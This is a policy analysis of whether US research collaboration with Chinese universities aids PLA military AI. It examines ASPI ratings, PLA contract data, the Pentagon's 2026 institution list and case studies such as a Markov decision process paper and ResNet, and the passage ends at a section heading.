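McFaul and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the PLA's contract records. They warn that blanket restrictions could disrupt productive partnerships and undermine American scientific leadership. Coauthor Sam Bresnick said in remarks published by CSET that "there's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy." McFaul and colleagues call instead for "granular, empirically grounded risk assessments", which they say will require sustained investment in new tools.

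Their own data show why the choice of partner is an unreliable guide to risk. Two universities that ASPI had rated "low risk" won PLA contracts for AI-related work. A ban limited to the well-known defense universities would have missed both, but extending it to every university with a PLA contract would cover much ordinary science.

### Can anyone sort AI research?

Gordon Houlden, a Canadian specialist on China, advised his country's parliament that Canada should keep collaborating on health and the environment but not on sensitive technology, according to openparliament.ca. That advice is easy to apply to river pollution or missile guidance, but harder to apply to AI because the same method can have civilian or military uses.

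Wagner and Simon have drafted a detailed scheme that sorts fields by the kind of harm, its likelihood and its consequences. A field is green, or fully open, when all three are low. It is yellow, or limited to allies or subject to case-by-case scrutiny, when at least one is elevated. It is red when two or more are high or when the consequences alone would be catastrophic. They place AI in red for now, but suggest that theoretical machine learning and language processing might move to yellow or green, and computer vision and autonomous decisions to yellow. Military targeting would stay red. They don't settle how to classify dual-use research, although it accounts for most of the problem.

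Even two of the leading advocates of openness put AI in the closed category by default. Their suggested ordering of AI subfields is doubtful. It puts language processing near the open end, yet the PLA's procurement requests include software that reads news and social media to forecast political crises. An army can want a text classifier as much as an image classifier, so the subfield is a weak guide to military use.

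The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, already reviews research proposals with a decision matrix (2026). Reviewers check the key people on a proposal for four things: membership in certain foreign talent programs, foreign funding, patents, and ties to institutions on government lists. The department will not fund planned research with a listed institution. If a scientist has only published with someone from such an institution in the past five years, the department requires safeguards but does not treat the papers as grounds for rejection. The matrix is a usable way to sort partners and people, although its definition of affiliation leaves out students, so a doctorate from Beihang would not count as a tie. None of the four factors concerns what the research does, so two projects with the same staff would get the same result even if one dealt with crop diseases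 and the other with target recognition.

Reading titles and abstracts would not fill that gap reliably. In *The Securitization of Science*, Wagner (2026) compared about 4,000 computer science papers from Chinese institutions published in 2014–2017 with 5,000 from 2019–2023. Security-related words became less common in these papers but more common in the field worldwide. Wagner suggests that authors adapted their language to political pressure. The data are preliminary, and some authors may have changed their subjects instead of their wording. But if she is even partly right, keyword screening will miss the more cautious authors.

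A more promising approach would look beyond the method to the data, equipment and intended use. Suppose two groups use the same algorithm to coordinate robots. One tests it in a simulated warehouse and publishes everything, while the other adjusts it to radio links and flight data supplied by a Chinese defense laboratory. A reviewer couldn't distinguish the projects by their algorithm but could easily do so by their data. Many projects fall between these two and would be harder to judge, as would a warehouse project whose Chinese author later adapts the code for drones.

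None of these schemes has a record of separating projects that helped the PLA from projects that did not. Testing one would require a set of projects with known outcomes, including some where knowledge reached a military system. Judging each project is a sensible aim, but it is not yet a proven method for AI.

### Where the camps part

Few people in this debate deny that China wants foreign knowledge or that the Seven Sons work for the defense industry. The disagreement is about four narrower questions.

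One question is whether the partners do military AI work. The dispute has moved from the Seven Sons toward China's large comprehensive universities, because the Pentagon's enlarged list includes Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Simon told China Daily that Washington was becoming less willing to distinguish elite civilian universities from traditional defense institutions. Yet Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 of the PLA contracts in the data McFaul and colleagues collected. Both sides can be right, because a university may supply the PLA while most of its scientists take no part in that work. Evidence about specific laboratories and researchers would therefore be more useful than evidence about whole universities.

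Defenders of openness and the House committee also disagree about what a Chinese partner gets beyond the published text. The defenders are right that coauthorship adds almost nothing to the risk if the partner gets only what every reader gets, but the committee has a serious case if the partner also gets working code, unpublished data or months of advice.

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone has traced a case of collaboration helping the PLA. The House Select Committee on the CCP says its case studies already show Pentagon-funded research "fueling" PLA programs, including in AI. Wagner and Simon reply that the present policy did not come from an evidence-based assessment. The underlying disagreement is over the burden of proof. Those who favor restriction would not wait for a documented transfer, because weapons programs are secret, while their critics think that without one,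 there is no clear limit on what can be treated as suspect.

The last disagreement is about how China would fare without foreign help. Simon and Fred Teng, who heads the America China Public Affairs Institute, both told China Daily that restrictions were unlikely to halt China's scientific development. That is very likely true, but help that brings a military capability forward by a year is still material aid. Some of Wagner's own figures suggest that China still benefits from partners abroad. From 2018 to 2022, China's papers with foreign coauthors were cited 1.7 to 1.9 times as often as the world average for their fields, while its purely domestic papers began that period below the average. The gap may arise partly because foreign scientists choose the strongest Chinese groups, who would have done well anyway, and citations don't measure military use. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume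 that China's rise has made foreign help worthless.

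## How well the universities' military AI work is documented

Several universities' military AI work is now well documented, although people who doubt that joint research helps the PLA often say it is not. The PLA has published notices that name a project and the supplier that won it, and the Seven Sons won more than a hundred AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. There is a great deal of evidence on universities' ties to the defense industry, less on the AI work they sell to the PLA, and almost none on whether any of that work ended up in equipment that a unit uses. Documentation is also better for some universities, such as Northwestern Polytechnical University, than for others, such as Fudan, so critics and defenders of collaboration can both be right about the universities they have in mind.

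### What ASPI's ratings measure

The best-known public source on the ties is Joske's *The China Defence Universities Tracker*, which sorted about 160 universities, companies and institutes by level of risk. It rated 92 of them "very high" risk: 52 PLA institutions, eight institutions belonging to security or intelligence agencies, China's 12 leading arms conglomerates and 20 civilian universities, among which it counts the Seven Sons. Another 23 universities were rated "high" and 44 "medium" or "low". Joske relied mainly on Chinese-language material that universities and government agencies had put online. He looked at who supervises a university, which defense laboratories it hosts, what secret work it is allowed to do, and whether it has a history of espionage or illegal exports.

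Supervision is the easiest of these to establish. At least 68 universities were officially part of the defense system or under SASTIND's supervision, and arms conglomerates helped supervise nine.

The universities' laboratories are more informative about the work itself. Joske found more than 160 defense laboratories inside civilian universities. The PLA and SASTIND jointly oversee the most prestigious type, and 39 of these were on civilian campuses. The education ministry has its own type, with 53 laboratories at 32 universities. The defense laboratories' English names often leave out the word "defense", and the education ministry's laboratories are usually labeled "B-category", so a foreign scientist who reads only a partner's English web page can easily miss the defense connection.

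A secrecy credential licenses a whole university or company to join classified weapons projects. The state secrets administration, the equipment department of the Central Military Commission, and SASTIND oversee and grant the credentials, and holders must meet standards for handling classified research and the people who do it. There are three classes, roughly equivalent to top secret, secret and confidential, and each lets the holder join projects up to that level. Many PLA tenders require bidders to have a credential. By late 2017 more than 150 universities held one of some class, so having one does little to distinguish a university. The top class is more informative, because Joske identified only eight universities that held it, including all of the Seven Sons.

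The last kind of evidence is misconduct. Joske linked at least 15 civilian universities to espionage, export violations or China's nuclear weapons program, and Harbin Engineering University alone to five cases. American prosecutors alleged in one indictment that an executive at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics invited a GE Aviation engineer to lecture there, then introduced him to a Chinese intelligence officer who wanted data on jet engine fan blades. A case like this is a good reason to distrust an institution's invitations, but it is weak evidence about AI research, and it concerns alleged theft rather than collaboration.

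All of this evidence describes what a university is equipped and permitted to do. Northwestern Polytechnical University's defense laboratory for drones had received more than 420 million yuan since 2001, and that much money very likely produced something of military use. But the funding total does not show which drones or software resulted, or which military units use them. The ratings also do not separate AI from other defense research, so a laboratory for armor materials counts as a defense laboratory just as one for target recognition does.

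### What the award notices record

Contracts are more direct evidence of military AI work. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Most announce the winner of a competition, and the rest announce a purchase from a single chosen supplier. Notices normally give the product or service and the winner, and about three-quarters also give the price.

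The researchers first searched the notices for Chinese terms such as "neural network", "unmanned" and "algorithm". They then sorted the results by checking the project titles against a longer list of terms and, separately, by using a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to classify each notice according to a written definition. They accepted the result when the two methods agreed and had a person decide the rest.

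The definition was broad. It excluded medical systems but included any purchase that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, hardware that could run them, or the collection, processing or labeling of data. A title could count as AI-related if it contained terms such as "server", "data", "simulation" or "experiment". Some of the 2,857 contracts are therefore probably for ordinary computing work.

The collection is also incomplete. It contains no classified contracts, and McFaul and colleagues warn that it may not be representative of what the PLA buys. Some notices from the first four months of 2023 are missing, which makes the trend hard to judge. For May to December, the count rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. The study gives this increase as 16 percent, but those figures work out to 20 percent. Some 767 notices have no price, and prices are missing most often for research institutions,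 at 36 percent of their contracts.

Within these limits, the evidence on the Seven Sons is solid. All seven won AI-related contracts, 114 in total. Northwestern Polytechnical University won the most, with 33, while Harbin Engineering University won ten and Nanjing University of Science and Technology nine.

Harbin Engineering University's contracts include a "mission reconstruction model" for swarms of unmanned underwater vehicles that keep their own formation. Judging by the title, this is probably software that reassigns the swarm's tasks when circumstances change, such as when it loses a vehicle. Northwestern Polytechnical University won about $167,000 in January 2024 to develop a decision-control system that combines human and machine judgment and takes in several kinds of input. Two months earlier, it had won almost $700,000 to design and verify an algorithm for "a certain model", wording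 that conceals the algorithm's purpose. Nanjing University of Science and Technology won a contract for a controller to simulate dexterous robotic manipulation, which could be used equally well in a factory or a bomb-disposal unit.

McFaul and colleagues correctly conclude that the defense universities do applied research and development for the PLA as well as basic science. Their finding refutes the broad claim that no one has documented the universities' military AI work. But the award notices do not show whether a project succeeded or whether its results were used, because an award commits the buyer to pay for work that the supplier has mostly still to do.

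### How much the universities supply

The 114 contracts are 4 percent of the 2,857. All research institutions together won 423, or about 15 percent, including 92 won by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organization. The true number for universities is somewhat higher, because McFaul and colleagues classified only the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts, which generally leaves out universities with only one.

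The universities' share is even smaller by value. Research institutions received $43.4 million of the $535.5 million in disclosed awards, about 8 percent. Their contracts averaged about $161,000, against about $747,000 for state-owned companies. Research institutes belonging to those companies won 121 contracts, almost the same number as the Seven Sons, but theirs were worth $132.9 million, or at least a million dollars each on average. Private vendors, another route by which AI reaches the PLA, won 764 contracts of about the same size as the universities'.

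On the public record, the universities are minor suppliers that mostly sell small pieces of work. But price is a poor measure of military value. An algorithm costs little compared with an aircraft, and a $160,000 project on how underwater vehicles regroup could matter more to the PLA than several million dollars' worth of servers.

The public record also covers only a small part of the universities' military AI work. No one has published the total value of the Seven Sons' AI contracts, but at the average price for research institutions, their 114 contracts over two years would come to about $18 million. Harbin Institute of Technology alone spent 1.973 billion yuan on defense research in 2018, close to $300 million at the time and about sixteen times the estimated two-year AI total for all seven universities. The two sums are not directly comparable, because Harbin's covers every field from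 spacecraft to welding. Still, most of the money clearly comes from sources that do not appear in these notices, such as state research funds, classified contracts and work for the arms conglomerates. The conglomerates issue some of the notices, but the PLA issues most.

So the 4 percent does not measure the Seven Sons' share of Chinese military AI. Secrecy probably makes them look less important than they are relative to private vendors, since all seven hold top-secret credentials and few small software firms have a comparable history with the PLA. Their importance relative to the state-owned companies is much harder to judge, because those companies have secret contracts too.

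According to two footnotes in the study, Northwestern Polytechnical University has a national research center for drone systems and Harbin Engineering University has a key laboratory for cognitive AI, but neither the center nor the laboratory appears in the award notices for 2023 or 2024. The universities may sign contracts in their own names, the laboratories may do no work for the PLA, or the work may be secret. So far, nobody has matched the list of laboratories to the list of contracts.

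### Whether a high rating predicts a contract

The notices also make it possible to test ASPI's ratings. Of the 51 universities that won at least two AI-related contracts, 29 were rated "high" or "very high", 14 were rated "medium" or "low", and eight were not in the tracker.

If the ratings had changed little since 2019, about 28 of the 43 civilian universities in the top two levels (roughly 65 percent) won at least two contracts, compared with 14 of the 44 in the lower levels (roughly 32 percent). Size may explain part of the difference, because large engineering universities tend to have both more defense ties and more contracts of every kind. Still, the ratings do seem to be related to which universities work for the PLA on AI, even though they were not designed to measure that.

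The ratings also miss a good deal, and a dean who relied on them alone would have had little warning about two universities that won contracts. Beijing University of Technology, which was not in the tracker, won three, including one for prototype hardware that lets a swarm of unmanned vehicles navigate together. Beijing Jiaotong University, rated "medium", won seven, including one to analyze uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error.

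Military AI work at two of the most prestigious civilian universities is clearly documented. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's contracts include research on controlling a neural network that makes decisions. Tsinghua won seven contracts. One was for software that generates virtual targets for drones, which McFaul and colleagues think may help the PLA stress-test the drones' targeting systems.

### Requests that name no supplier

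CSET's second study examines the PLA's requests for proposals. It has more detail than the first on what the PLA wants but much less on who provides it. Probasco and colleagues found many requests related to detecting things under water, including software to build three-dimensional images of small submerged objects and to help torpedoes home in on a target. The researchers connect these requests to China's worry about American submarines. Other requests were for tools to collect video, audio and text in at least ten languages to make deepfakes, or for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit.

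Nobody has publicly traced a particular PLA request to a university, then to a finished product and a unit that uses it. Harbin Engineering University's swarm model fits the undersea requests well, but that match is only suggestive. The two CSET collections cover the same two years and contain more than three times as many requests as award notices. The PLA may have canceled or reissued some requests, and it may have kept many awards private, so outsiders cannot tell which requests led to an award.

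The requests are also hard for anyone else to check. They are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues did not cite individual documents because of their sensitivity. The researchers did not count requests by task, since many were vague or covered several tasks at once. They included some requests about space even though they could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. They also assumed, reasonably, that maritime requests had a military or security purpose because the PLA had made them.

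McFaul and colleagues think the PLA made these requests so explicit to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional defense industry. If so, newcomers are most visible in public tenders, and long-standing partners like the Seven Sons may get more of their work by invitation. Public tenders may therefore understate the universities' role. McFaul and colleagues also note that a supplier who does well on a public contract can go on to win non-public ones.

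### The PLA's own universities

Contracts are a poor way to study NUDT because it is part of the PLA, and the armed forces can assign it research without holding a competition or publishing a notice. Although NUDT has the clearest military mission, it may therefore appear less often in procurement records than a civilian university that wins a few small contracts. A lack of award notices is not evidence that NUDT does little military AI work.

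Papers and patents are more useful here. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried by the news site MyJoyOnline in July 2026, found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese AI systems for defense. This technique, called distillation, uses a powerful model's answers to train a smaller, specialized one. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, examined PLA patent applications and found designs for using generative AI to write intelligence reports from public sources, process satellite images and pick out events in text. In December 2024 a state-owned defense institute applied for a patent on training a military language model with five kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and information from human sources.

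These documents are good evidence that military researchers build AI for military purposes, but weaker evidence that the military uses it, because an inventor can patent a method that nobody ever adopts. They also describe the military research system as a whole better than they describe any one university in it. An earlier Reuters report on the PLA's use of AI drew on patents and papers from universities and defense firms, but those institutions did not answer Reuters' questions.

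Military interest in NUDT's AI research is close to certain. There is much less public evidence about which fielded systems use that research, and even less about whether a foreign coauthor contributed to them. Anyone arguing about NUDT can therefore focus on what its foreign partners gave it, without first establishing that the university serves the military.

### What the July 2026 list shows

The Pentagon's Section 1286 list can look like official confirmation that the universities do military work. The July 2026 update, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, includes NUDT and all of the Seven Sons. According to Herald Business' *Pentagon adds 88 Chinese research institutions to sanctions list; Beijing vows retaliation*, the update has about ten more Chinese entries than the year before, and the new entries include Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong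 and Shandong universities.

The list gives only each institution's names and country. A few of the names indicate a research area. One is a laboratory at Shenzhen University whose title includes "ATR", the usual abbreviation for automatic target recognition, and another is Xidian University's defense laboratory for radar signal processing. Fudan's entry just reads "Fudan University", which doesn't indicate a research area.

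In its announcement, the Department of War said it listed these institutions because it had confirmed activities there that make misappropriation of US-funded research more likely. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) reports that the department did not detail its evidence against individual institutions, and that the relevant activities can include military or intelligence links, transfers of sensitive technology and participation in state talent programs. A university could therefore be listed without doing any military AI work.

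In The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*, Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, went further and said that every listed institution had shown problematic behavior. He added that "in many cases" the department had documented the diversion of American research funding, but he did not say whether Fudan was one of them. The department bases its updates partly on intelligence, so it may have information about Fudan that it cannot publish and that outside readers cannot assess.

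The fullest public case comes from Kharon, a firm that sells data on security risks, and it concerns computer chips. Fudan's School of Microelectronics lists military-civil fusion among its guiding goals. In July 2025 the university signed a cooperation agreement with Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a chip company whose customers include the PLA. Two months later the US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List for supplying China's military and for acquiring American components to support military modernization. This connects Fudan to the armed forces, and military AI needs chips. But the evidence against the company is stronger than the evidence against the university, and none of it identifies an AI project that Fudan carried out for the PLA. Fudan is also absent from Joske's 2019 list of universities under SASTIND's supervision, and McFaul and colleagues do not mention it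 in their discussion of civilian universities. Fudan could still have won contracts, because they name only a handful of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts.

The evidence against Shanghai Jiao Tong is much stronger. Kharon reported that one of its laboratories worked on hypersonic weapons, including parts for anti-ship missiles, and that at least five of its schools hold licenses for military-quality research or products. Together with its PLA contracts for AI, this leaves little doubt that it does military work. The evidence on Shandong University falls between the two. SASTIND supervises the university, which hosts three of the education ministry's defense laboratories, but those facts do not show what it does in AI.

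| University | Main public sign of a military tie | AI-related PLA contracts, 2023–2024 | July 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical | One of the Seven Sons; top-secret credentials | 33 | Listed |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong | SASTIND supervision; hypersonics laboratory | 15 | Newly added |
| Harbin Engineering | One of the Seven Sons; top-secret credentials | 10 | Listed |
| Tsinghua | SASTIND supervision; agreements with missile makers | 7 | One policy center only |
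| East China Normal | Few known; rated "low" risk | 5 | Not listed |
| Nankai | Few known; rated "low" risk | 3 | Not listed |
| Fudan | Partnership with a chip company that supplies the PLA | None named in the study's discussion | Newly added |

The table shows that the Pentagon's list does not match the public evidence on AI. Tsinghua has seven contracts, but the Pentagon lists only its Center for International Security and Strategy, which studies policy. East China Normal and Nankai have contracts but are not on the list. The Pentagon made the list to protect American research money and may have had good reasons unrelated to AI, so the mismatch does not prove that it chose badly. But whether a university is on the list is not evidence of whether it builds AI for the PLA.

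The list may soon grow. Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026), a press release from October, asks the Pentagon to add 58 universities, 62 laboratories and 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tsinghua is among the universities, according to UA.News' *US committee chair urges Pentagon to list 120 Chinese institutions*. Unlike the Pentagon, the committee describes the kinds of evidence it relies on, and it sent a detailed annex. Much of that evidence is about ties, such as formal agreements, oversight and joint support from SASTIND, and it has the same weakness as ASPI's indicators. The committee also cites military research and procurement, which is more useful in a dispute about AI because a foreign scientist can at least learn from a named contract which problem a prospective partner is working on for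 the PLA.

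## What a jointly written AI paper gives away

Anyone in China can read a published paper, so ending a collaboration mainly denies the PLA what the partners tell, show or lend each other while they work. It also denies the PLA the paper itself, but only if the foreign authors could not have written it without their Chinese colleagues.

### What readers get and what coauthors get

A finished AI paper normally gives readers the problem, the method, the results and enough detail to check them, and often the code as well. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) comes with public source code for all its results, so a stranger can run the same experiments as a colleague. When the code is private, readers have to rebuild it from the description, which may take a few days for a short algorithm but months for a large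 system whose behavior depends on settings missing from the paper. Similarly, anyone can download a public benchmark, but only a partner can use sonar recordings that a laboratory keeps private.

A coauthor's head start is usually short in AI, because researchers tend to post a preprint, a public version of the paper, before a journal has reviewed it. The head start lasts from the day the method works until the preprint appears, even if the journal publishes the paper years later.

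Papers seldom include failed attempts, so coauthors know better than readers which approaches to skip. Nobody has measured how much time this saves, and it surely differs between a simple proof and a robot that took a year to balance. Coauthors also learn before outsiders do which problem a group has chosen, and they hear about the problems it considered and dropped.

Access to computers usually ends with the project, and it does not always benefit the Chinese side. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes a 2024 paper on hydrogen production, written with US Army funding by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Peking University. The paper acknowledges the use of two Tianhe supercomputers, which NUDT developed, so the computing power came from China. The committee worries about exposing American-sponsored work to China's defense establishment,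 which is a reasonable concern about confidentiality.

### The Markov decision process paper

The committee's first case study is a 2025 paper by authors at the University of Texas at Austin, Arizona State University, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang. The Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Office and NASA supported the authors. This is very probably the paper that a commentary in The Diplomat said dealt with swarm missions. It actually addresses a more abstract problem about Markov decision processes.

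A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For a delivery drone, the state might be its position and remaining battery, and the actions might be to fly on or turn back. An unpredictable headwind makes the next mile's battery use uncertain. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Engineers usually add a reward for good outcomes and look for the strategy that yields the most reward. Finding that strategy is the central problem in AIhub's *Making optimal decisions without having all the cards in hand* (2025), an introduction for general readers.

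The committee writes that such frameworks have direct defense applications, including autonomous systems, electronic warfare and cyber defense. This is true of MDPs in general, but they are also standard textbook material. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) covers them and calls them a "cornerstone" of decision-making under uncertainty. Beihang is already familiar with them too, since its research site lists *FMMDP* (2026), a paper on spotting failures in systems that rely on MDPs, such as self-driving cars. Any military value specific to the joint paper must therefore come from what it adds to the framework.

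The preprint of *On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes* (Duan, Savas and colleagues, 2021) starts with several candidate MDPs that have the same states and actions but different probabilities. One candidate correctly describes the situation, but the decision-maker doesn't know which, and must choose actions so that the results eventually show which one it is.

To measure how hard it is to tell two candidates apart, the authors use a quantity called the Bhattacharyya coefficient. For every possible sequence of states and actions, one takes the probability of that sequence under each candidate, multiplies the two, and takes the square root. The coefficient is the sum over all sequences:

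B = Σ √(P₁ × P₂)

B is 1 if the two candidates predict exactly the same behavior and 0 if no sequence is possible under both. It never rises as the observations continue, and the chance of picking the wrong candidate shrinks to zero exactly when B does. Duan and colleagues prove when a strategy can achieve this. It must either return infinitely often to choices for which the candidates predict different outcomes or eventually produce an event that only one candidate allows. For two candidates, their algorithm quickly finds such a strategy or establishes that none exists. With more candidates, its running time can grow exponentially, because it may have to examine nearly every subset of them, and twenty candidates have about a million subsets.

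They try the method in two simulations. In one, a person wanders through a town, represented as an eight-by-eight grid, and tends toward a public area such as a park. Ordinary visitors behave the same whether or not anyone is watching closely, but intruders tend to leave when active surveillance begins. Under surveillance, an intruder takes a given step out of the park with probability 0.35 and a visitor with probability 0.15. For steps that stay inside, the two probabilities are reversed. Each observed step therefore raises or lowers the odds that the person is an intruder by a factor of 7/3. Starting from even odds, the simulation reaches 98 percent confidence that the person is an intruder, its stopping point, once steps out of the park outnumber steps inside it by five. In the other simulation, a shop with ten products identifies which of six types of customer it is serving from how the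 customer responds to recommendations.

The Army grant is titled "Synthesis of Strategies for Information Integrity and Manipulation in Adversarial Environments", which fits the paper fairly well, since the paper concerns actions that make an opponent reveal something. The Navy grant's title, "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems", fits only loosely. The paper involves no swarm or attack, and its only mission is identifying the right candidate. It comes closest to the Navy grant's subject in a remark that one could monitor several people by repeating the calculation for each. A research grant often supports a professor's wider line of work, so its title is a poor guide to what a single paper contains.

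The dates are a bigger problem for the committee's example. When the preprint appeared in December 2021, three of the authors were in Austin, one was at Arizona State and one was at Oxford. None gave a Chinese affiliation. The Army grant began in August 2023, about twenty months after the preprint. *On the detection of Markov decision processes* (Duan, Savas and colleagues, 2025) appeared in its final form in the journal Automatica more than three years after the preprint, and it lists the two Chinese universities because authors had changed jobs. Rui Yan, the Oxford author, stayed there until June 2024 and then joined Beihang, according to Yan's website. The Shanghai Jiao Tong affiliation is most likely Xiaoming Duan's. An engineer at Beihang could have downloaded the theorem and the step-by-step algorithms two and a half years before Yan arrived.

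This makes the paper a much weaker example of a defense university gaining research through collaboration, but some of the committee's concern remains. By 2025, two authors at Chinese universities were finishing a paper with colleagues who held current Navy and Army grants, and could have heard about unpublished work from them. *Corrigendum to 'On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes'* (2026) has the same five authors, so some contact probably continued. There is no public evidence that either author at a Chinese university passed anything to the PLA.

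To use the method to find intruders near an airbase, the PLA would need realistic probabilities, because Duan and colleagues chose 0.35 and 0.15 only for their demonstration. It would have to estimate them from records of how intruders behave, and intruders are rare. Misjudging how common intruders are would not matter in the long run, but one of the candidate descriptions has to be correct. An intruder who learned to stay put under surveillance would look just like a visitor, and no strategy could tell the two apart. Reaching a decision could also take a long time. If one person in a thousand were an intruder, the required surplus of steps out of the park would rise from five to thirteen, and few people walk in and out of a park that often.

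The method also assumes that the system always knows exactly where the person is, but real sensors are noisy. Other researchers are working openly on this problem. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026), for example, deals with candidates whose states the decision-maker can only partly observe. Even with that solved, the PLA would have to connect cameras or radar to software that can follow one person through a crowd, and then test the whole system outdoors against people trying to beat it. The theorem helps very little with this engineering and testing, which make up most of the work.

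### ResNet

The MDP paper is a modest result, and a breakthrough might give the institution behind it a longer lead. ResNet, an image-recognition method that four researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory developed in 2015, is a good test of this. Neural networks process an image in layers, and before ResNet, networks with many layers were hard to train. The researchers added shortcuts that carry the input past each group of layers, so that the group only has to learn a correction to it. Networks could then have many more layers and be more accurate.

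The team put the paper online immediately after winning that year's ImageNet contest, according to MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019), and Microsoft's competitors soon adopted the method. Microsoft's advantage from developing it was probably short-lived. ResNet was easy to copy because it made one addition to a kind of network that many groups already used. The paper had more than 25,000 citations by July 2019, and the method was a core part of AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself.

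Anyone could use ResNet once it was published, but only a few employers got the researchers behind it. Kaiming He joined Facebook's AI laboratory in California in 2016. Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun went to Megvii, a Chinese image-recognition company that the US government put on its Entity List in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang. Shaoqing Ren helped found Momenta, a self-driving car company in Beijing. Kaiming He and Sun had worked together since about 2009, and readers could not get that experience from the paper. Megvii could have used ResNet without hiring anyone, but hiring Zhang and Sun gave it people who could develop the next method.

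The laboratory belonged to a company, and the case does not involve the PLA. It is also unclear whether an American institution gave the authors their skills. All four had earned their degrees at universities in mainland China or Hong Kong, and apparently none had lived or worked abroad before the paper came out. Still, the laboratory trained many future leaders of Chinese AI companies, and MacroPolo judges that China's AI industry would have developed significantly later without it.

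Publication also depended on where the authors worked. MacroPolo considers what would have happened if Washington had forced Microsoft to close the laboratory in 2012. The researchers might have moved to Microsoft's American headquarters, Baidu or a Chinese university. Any of these would probably have published ResNet too, whereas a military laboratory might have kept it secret.

### Research closer to military use

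Some research starts from a problem that already resembles a military one. Two of the MDP paper's authors have done such research, so it is possible to compare research topics while keeping the researchers the same.

UC Santa Barbara's *Publications of R. Yan* includes a 2022 paper on capture strategies that Yan and Duan wrote with Francesco Bullo, a professor there, and two other colleagues. It concerns a reach-avoid game, in which attackers try to reach a protected area and defenders try to catch them first. The title mentions three dimensions, players of different kinds, and "matching", which here means assigning defenders to attackers. Duan's own publication list has "Maximum-Matching" in the title, so the aim was presumably to catch as many attackers as possible. If the players are drones, the game closely resembles air defense, though an airport could use the same mathematics to keep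 hobbyists' drones off its runways.

This paper also involved direct contact between an American and a Chinese university. Yan was a doctoral student at Tsinghua when he began a year in Santa Barbara with Bullo in February 2019, and his Tsinghua supervisor appears to be a coauthor. Yan, Duan and Bullo published another paper together in 2024, on a version of the game named for a "homicidal chauffeur", a pursuer that is fast but cannot turn sharply.

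The capture paper would leave an air force less to do than the theorem about MDPs, but the air force would still need radar to locate the attackers, interceptors that fly as the equations assume, and radio links that survive jamming. Chinese defense universities publish on some of these steps themselves. *Reach-Avoid Differential Graphical Games for Single Evader and Multiple Pursuers* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which is on Northwestern Polytechnical University's site, allows for vehicles with more complicated dynamics, limits on their controls and restricted communication. *A geometric approach to reach-avoid games with time limits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues), from Beijing Institute of Technology, adds a deadline because real vehicles run out of energy. American engineers can read both papers as easily as Chinese engineers can read Bullo's.

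Among the committee's examples, a 2023 paper on robot swarms is much closer to military use than the one about MDPs, both in its subject and in its Chinese partner's ties to the armed forces. The Navy's international research office paid for it, and the committee names Beihang but not the foreign partner. The paper studies how a large swarm can change formation to suit its task, using a hierarchy that the robots organize among themselves. Xingjian Wang, a Beihang co-author, works on aircraft control systems and had been secretary-general of a "Military Working Committee".

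Another 2023 paper, by researchers at the University of Michigan and Beihang, is about searching for moving targets. Its strategies fix the whole search in advance, which would suit a drone that cannot receive new orders. A user would still have to find out how often the drone's own sensors miss a target or report one that isn't there.

A subject like this makes the published paper more useful to any reader in the PLA. To establish that Beihang gained from being a coauthor, the committee would have to show that its partners shared flight software, robots or test results that they left out of the paper. The committee does not show that they did.

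In underwater sensing and radar target recognition, how close research is to military use depends largely on data. *AoI-MDP* (2025), a paper from an AI conference in Philadelphia, adapts a Markov decision process to underwater tasks, and anyone can study its equations. But to recognize submarines, a navy needs recordings of them at different speeds and in different waters. Similarly, a radar group can start from a public image classifier such as ResNet, but must then train it on radar images of the vehicles it wants to find. A foreign partner who supplied such recordings or images would give a Chinese coauthor something valuable that readers of the paper don't get. If both sides used only public or simulated data, the coauthor would gain far less, even if the paper's title mentioned submarines.

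## Training, visits and knowledge that is not written down

A research partner can email sonar recordings and flight software, but skill is harder to transfer. People mostly learn it by working beside someone who already has it, which is why critics of collaboration worry about doctoral students and visitors as well as papers.

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists rely on tacit knowledge, because people know more than they can put into words. Most adults can ride a bicycle, for example, but few could explain how they keep their balance. The sociologist Harry Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, defines it more practically as anything scientists can pass on through personal contact that nobody has set out in formulas, diagrams or instructions, whether or not somebody could. That includes tricks an expert keeps quiet about,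 details a journal has no room for, and habits whose importance neither teacher nor learner has noticed. A visitor might pick up a trick in one conversation, but learning a habit usually means watching someone work.

### Lasers, sapphire and bombs

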